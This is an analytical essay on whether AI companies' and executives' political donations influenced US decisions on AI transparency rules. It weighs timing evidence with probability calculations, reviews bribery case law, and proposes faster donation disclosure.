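State legislation offers more cases to study, with roughly 200 AI laws passed between the start of 2025 and mid-July 2026. A researcher could pick out the laws that require disclosure, add similar bills that failed, and record which duties each bill lost between its first and last versions. Donation limits vary by state, so the researcher could then check whether bills lose more duties where companies face looser limits. But states with looser limits may also be friendlier to business in general, so it would be better to compare bills in the same state before and after it changed its limits.

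## What the order of dates can and cannot prove

Because there are only about a dozen decisions on AI transparency to compare, people who link donations to weaker rules mostly rely on dates. They point out that a donor gave money and that, weeks or months later, an official did what the donor wanted. In a December 2025 newsletter, the Brennan Center argued that it was "no coincidence" that Trump's order against state AI laws came after the industry had put millions of dollars into campaigns. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the same order "an early return" on technology companies' efforts to cultivate Trump. Both may be right, but several other causes would produce the same sequence, and chance would produce it fairly often.

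### Five explanations for the same sequence

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The gift changed the decision | The official moves away from an earlier position after the gift, and decides similar matters differently when no donor cares |
| The gift bought access | Donors get meetings that similar non-donors do not, and policy shifts after the meetings |
| The gift rewarded a position already taken | The official commits first, and the donor stops giving if the official changes course |
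| The gift insured against punishment | Donors give to whoever holds power, even people they disagree with, and avoid penalties that non-donors suffer |
| Donor and official shared an outlook | They agreed before any gift, and the official is just as helpful to like-minded firms that give nothing |

More than one of these can be true of the same gift. *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member* (Lubin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman praised Trump in December 2025 for his "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and for his growth-focused approach. Praising his willingness to engage fits access, and praising his approach to growth fits a shared outlook. Because Brockman was thanking a sitting president for what he had already done, the praise also fits a reward.

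A shared outlook alone doesn't explain the timing well. Brockman had given almost nothing before 2025, even in 2024, when a large donation could have helped elect Trump. He and his wife gave $25 million after Trump had taken office and could not run again. That makes access, reward or insurance more likely motives, although Brockman may have come to like Trump's policies during 2025.

It is hard to show from dates that Brockman's donation bought him access, because he had access before he gave. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026) records that he was at the White House on 21 January 2025 for the launch of a $500 billion data centre project that OpenAI was leading. He returned in November for a dinner with the Saudi crown prince. A timeline that started with his September donation would make the dinner look like access he had paid for.

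Meeting officials also does not guarantee favorable policy. In a July 2024 podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz complained that they had never met President Biden, but Horowitz said, as quoted by Techdirt, that they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. The Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule two months after the podcast.

Whether Sam Altman's smaller gifts look like rewards depends on when he made them. According to the Brennan Center, in 2025 he gave the legal maximum to Senator Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and to Representative Brett Guthrie, who backed the moratorium in the House. The gifts look like rewards if he made them after the two men took those positions, but any of the five explanations could fit if he made them before.

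The best example of donating as insurance comes from outside AI. Campaign Legal Center's *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2026), a running list of gifts and benefits, includes Jared Isaacman, whom Trump chose to lead NASA a week after Isaacman gave $2 million to the inaugural fund. Trump withdrew the nomination in May 2025, saying he had learned that Isaacman had given money to Democrats. In November Isaacman gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, and Trump nominated him again. Trump himself named donations as a reason, which is much better evidence than a date. But Isaacman is also an ally of Elon Musk, and Trump withdrew the nomination around the time he fell out with Musk and renewed it after they had made up.

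### How often chance produces a match

Suppose that *n* gifts fall at random over a year, and someone looks for a gift in the 90 days before a decision. A single gift misses that window with probability 1 − 90/365, or about 75%. The chance that all *n* gifts miss it is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one gift lands in the window is:

1 − (1 − 90/365)ⁿ

For four gifts this comes to 68%, and for eight gifts to 90%. The table adds a shorter and a longer window.

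| Window before the decision | One gift | Four gifts | Eight gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 29% | 50% |
| 90 days | 25% | 68% | 90% |
| 180 days | 49% | 93% | over 99% |

The formula assumes that each gift is equally likely to arrive on any day and that the dates of the gifts and the decision are all independent of one another. It also assumes that the whole window falls within the year being studied and that any of the gifts would have counted as a match.

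Real gifts do not always fit these assumptions. Lubin reported that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on the same day. Counting these as two independent gifts would raise the total from four to five and the calculated chance of a match from 68% to 76%, even though the dates had not changed. Clustered gifts cover fewer days than the formula assumes, so they produce fewer accidental matches.

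When gifts are spread evenly over the year, a decision is more likely to follow one closely by chance. The AI-linked gifts to MAGA Inc. that Raw Story listed came in January, March, June and September 2025, so roughly nine in ten days that year fell within 90 days after a gift. If officials had withdrawn the reporting rule at almost any time from mid-January to the end of November, a journalist would have found a recent gift.

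Donors may also time their donations around an upcoming decision, which would make a match more likely than the formula predicts. But the match wouldn't show the reason for the timing. The donor could have hoped to change the decision or feared it, or a fundraiser could have known when donors would be paying attention.

### How much a match should change a belief

A donation shortly before a decision is evidence of influence only to the extent that influence makes that timing more likely than chance does. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that donations influenced a particular decision. Suppose a gift in the previous 90 days would be 90% likely if they did, and 68% likely if they did not and four gifts were made at random times. Finding such a gift should then raise that person's estimate from 20% to about 25%.

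Out of 1,000 such decisions, donations would have influenced 200, and 180 of those would have a gift in the window. Of the other 800, 544 would have one by chance. That makes 724 decisions with a gift in the window, and donations would have influenced 180 of them, or about 25%. Finding a gift in the window should therefore raise the person's belief that donations influenced the decision from 20% to about 25%.

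With eight gifts in the year, a match would hardly change the belief that a donation influenced the decision, because chance would produce a match about as often as influence would. The absence of a gift in the window would be more informative. Donations influenced only 20 of the 276 decisions with no gift in the window, so the belief should fall to about 7%.

The 20% and the 90% are judgments, and other people will choose different numbers. Someone who starts at 50% should end at 57%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of 90 to 68, which is only about 1.3. To move a belief from 20% to 50%, evidence has to be four times as likely if donations mattered as if they did not.

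A defender of The Lever's account could reasonably object that *n* should be one, because the Brockmans' gift was far larger than the other AI gifts to MAGA Inc. that year. With a single gift, chance would produce a match only 25% of the time, and the same calculation would raise the belief from 20% to about 48%. But the objection holds only if the person counting chose to exclude gifts below, say, $20 million before seeing which gift came closest to the decision.

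### Choosing the pair afterwards

The Lever paired the Brockmans' September 2025 gift with the withdrawal of the reporting rule. The Revolving Door Project listed the same gift in a profile that credits Brockman with an essential role in the effort to override state AI laws, the subject of Trump's 11 December order. The gift might have affected both decisions, one or neither, but treating the two pairings as separate pieces of evidence counts the same gift twice.

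The same formula applies to decisions that follow a gift. If five decisions fall at random in the year after a gift, there is a 76% chance that at least one comes within 90 days. Federal officials made at least five notable decisions about AI in the year after September 2025: the withdrawal, the December order, the letter against Utah's bill, the review order of June 2026 and the export controls that followed it. A writer who wanted to link the gift to a decision could choose from any of these.

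Writers can also pair the same decision with different money, so the December order would have looked suspicious with or without the Brockmans' $25 million gift. Before MAGA Inc. had disclosed that gift, the Brennan Center's newsletter had already called the order's timing no coincidence. Claypool paired the same effort with $1.1 billion of spending by technology companies and their executives.

Some lists include gifts made after the decision, or on the same day. A committee funded almost entirely by David Sacks and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $1 million on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the review order with the shorter window that Sacks had wanted, according to the Campaign Legal Center. This could be a thank-you, a gift promised earlier or a coincidence. Counting gifts up to 90 days after a decision as well as 90 days before it doubles the period and, with four gifts, raises the chance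 of a coincidental match to 93%.

A very short gap between a donation and a decision is less convincing the more donors the writer looked through to find it. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes a $5 million gift to MAGA Inc. on 30 April 2026 from a subsidiary of the tobacco company Reynolds American. Within two weeks, Trump had met the company's representatives and the Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance that eased the way for flavoured e-cigarettes. For one donor picked in advance, a gap that short would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If 50 donors had each given once and each wanted one decision, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them got it within two weeks.

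The tobacco case is strong because Petry also reports that the agency skipped its usual process for making rules and that its commissioner resigned in protest. Those events are hard to explain as coincidence, and they would be equally strong evidence if the gift had come five months earlier. Nothing comparable is known about the withdrawal of the reporting rule.

### Five checks, in order

The early checks on this list are cheap, and a claim that fails them may not need the later ones.

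1. Find the date when the official first committed to the decision. For the reporting rule, counting back from Trump's first day in office instead of from the withdrawal leaves only the gift from Tools for Humanity. An early commitment does not settle the matter, because an official can act in the hope of a gift that comes later, but it rules out the simple version of the claim.

2. Fix the time window, and the kinds of gift that count, before looking at the dates. Ninety days before the order of 11 December was 12 September, so a gift made that month falls inside or outside the window depending on the day. Somebody who already knew the day could pick a window to suit. Pledges, such as the unpaid half of the Brockmans' promise to Leading the Future, should not count until the money arrives.

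3. List the gifts that came before unfavourable decisions. A list for Brockman would have to include the administration's pressure on OpenAI in June 2026, which PYMNTS reported. If donors lose about as often after giving as they do at other times, the matches mean little.

4. Compare donors with similar people who gave nothing or, where one rule binds a whole industry, compare that rule with others that no large donor cared about.

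5. Look for documents that record the request and the response. These might be a donor's memo asking for a particular clause, a dated draft in which the clause appears, or an email explaining why.

Paul Walczak, a nursing home executive who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, cited his mother's political donations in his pardon application. She gave MAGA Inc. $1 million in April 2025, attended a fundraising dinner and reportedly spoke to Trump, who then pardoned her son. The application proves that Walczak's side connected her donations with the request, but not that Trump did. A White House source told The New York Times that Trump was moved by a mother's plea.

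Investigators also need to know whether the official knew about the gift. This is probably the easy part to establish for Trump. Meredith O'Rourke, who ran his 2024 campaign's finances and leads fundraising for the White House ballroom, reportedly keeps him informed about who has donated, according to the Brennan Center.

A document linking a gift to a decision could be much stronger evidence than any date. Suppose investigators would find such a document in 20% of cases where donations mattered and in 1% of cases where they did not. Finding one would then raise the probability that donations mattered from 20% to about 83%. Failing to find one would lower it only to about 17%, because investigators would find no such document in most cases where donations mattered.

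### Why bribery law requires an exchange

To convict an American official of extortion for taking a political contribution, prosecutors must prove that the official took it in return for an explicit promise to do, or not do, something official. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *McCormick v. United States* (1991), when it overturned the conviction of a West Virginia legislator who had taken cash from a lobbyist for doctors trained abroad and had sponsored a bill to help them get licences. The justices reasoned that legislators constantly help constituents shortly before or after raising money from them. If that sequence were enough, prosecutors could charge almost anybody who runs for office.

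*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) narrowed what counts as the official's part in a bribe. Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his food supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. The Court held unanimously that setting up a meeting or hosting an event is not in itself an "official act". The official must make a decision or take action on a specific matter, agree to do so, or press another official to do so. Signing an order or withdrawing a rule would qualify, but a dinner or phone call with the president would not.

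In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials does not cover a reward given after an official act without an earlier agreement. A truck company had paid an Indiana mayor $13,000 after his city bought about $1.1 million worth of its trucks. A separate law forbids some such rewards to federal officials. A case against a president would be harder still, because the Court ruled the same year in *Trump v. United States* that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

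*Citizens United* decided which limits Congress may place on political spending, and the majority wrote that "ingratiation and access" are not corruption. Congress therefore cannot cap a super PAC's spending on the ground that donors get more meetings, even though Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that they do.

There are good reasons for such a strict criminal standard. A conviction can mean years in prison, a vague standard would let prosecutors choose which politicians to ruin, and voters expect officials to listen to supporters. But of the five explanations, only the first and perhaps the fourth could normally amount to bribery or extortion, and only with proof of an exchange or a threat. A gift could change a president's mind without anyone promising anything. The lack of prosecutions over AI donations is therefore weak evidence about whether the donations affected transparency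 rules.

### The case against waiting for proof of an exchange

Critics think these rulings miss most of money's influence. A donor who has given $25 million does not need to ask for anything if the official knows who gave it and what the donor wants. People with good lawyers also avoid explicit promises, so a standard that requires such a promise will mostly catch careless people. The Campaign Legal Center argues that large-scale spending affects who can run for office, how they campaign and which policies they support after winning, without a provable exchange.

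Richard Briffault, a Columbia law professor and former chair of New York City's Conflicts of Interest Board, made a similar point to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. He said that companies that give to projects the president favours may get better treatment in contracts, enforcement and the writing of rules. On this view, a researcher who finds no agreement between a company and the government has learned very little about whether the company's donation brought it better treatment.

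The critics are right that influence is much wider than bribery, but their argument can make a claim of influence impossible to refute. If neither a request nor a promise is needed, any favourable decision after a gift can count as a purchase. The Campaign Legal Center comes close to this when it lists each "benefit given to Trump" beside an "official action" and calls the pair a transaction. For some entries, there is little evidence beyond the order of events.

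The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of evidence. Sending someone to prison requires proof about that person, but a rule meant to reduce temptation doesn't. For example, the conflict-of-interest law that the White House waived for Sacks applies without anyone having to show that an official's shares would have changed a decision.

Campaign finance law has a similar rule for government contractors. Since 1940, Congress has barred them from making political contributions, whether or not they ask for anything (Bauer, 2026). In *The Politics of AI*, Bob Bauer, President Obama's former White House counsel, says the ban is very weak in practice, partly because corporations can get around it by setting up political committees. He proposes a stronger version for AI companies that sell to the government and thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold it. He cites a Forbes estimate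 that ten of the AI executives at a recent White House meeting on self-regulation had given $145 million towards the midterm elections. Much of that was personal money, so a ban would have to cover executives as well as companies to make much difference.

Claiming that donations *caused* a particular rule to fail requires evidence about that rule, but it takes less evidence to claim that donations on this scale create a serious risk of favouritism. The contractor ban shows that Congress can act on that risk.

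### Disclosures that would make better tests possible

The Supreme Court allows broad disclosure requirements. As Petry points out, it upheld disclosure requirements in *Citizens United* by eight votes to one because voters are entitled to know who is trying to influence them.

Faster reporting of donations would be the simplest improvement. If super PACs had to name large donors within two days year-round, researchers could record, before officials act, which decisions they expect a gift to affect. That would remove most of their freedom to match gifts with decisions afterwards. Groups can now time their spending so that donors' names appear only after the vote. Petry cites a super PAC that spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a 2026 Kentucky primary and didn't reveal its donors until the primary was over.

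Researchers also need to know who funds nonprofits. The Disclose Act, which has passed the House more than once, would make every group that spends on federal campaigns name its major donors. It might still miss some groups that matter for AI policy, because a group that only runs issue campaigns could fall outside the act. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that Innovation Council Action, the group Sacks endorsed, had spent directly on federal elections or given to federal committees.

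Published calendars that covered phone calls and fundraisers would help separate access from the other explanations. Drafting records would help even more with bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If legislators and governors' offices had to record who asked for each change to a disclosure rule, and when, nobody would need to infer the source of a clause from a list of donors. This might lead to less candid advice or more conversations on private phones, so it would be sensible to delay publication by a year.

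A dated public log of companies' requests to the federal review of new models and the answers they received, including refusals, would let researchers apply the tariff study's method to that review. The government could remove technical details before publishing the log.
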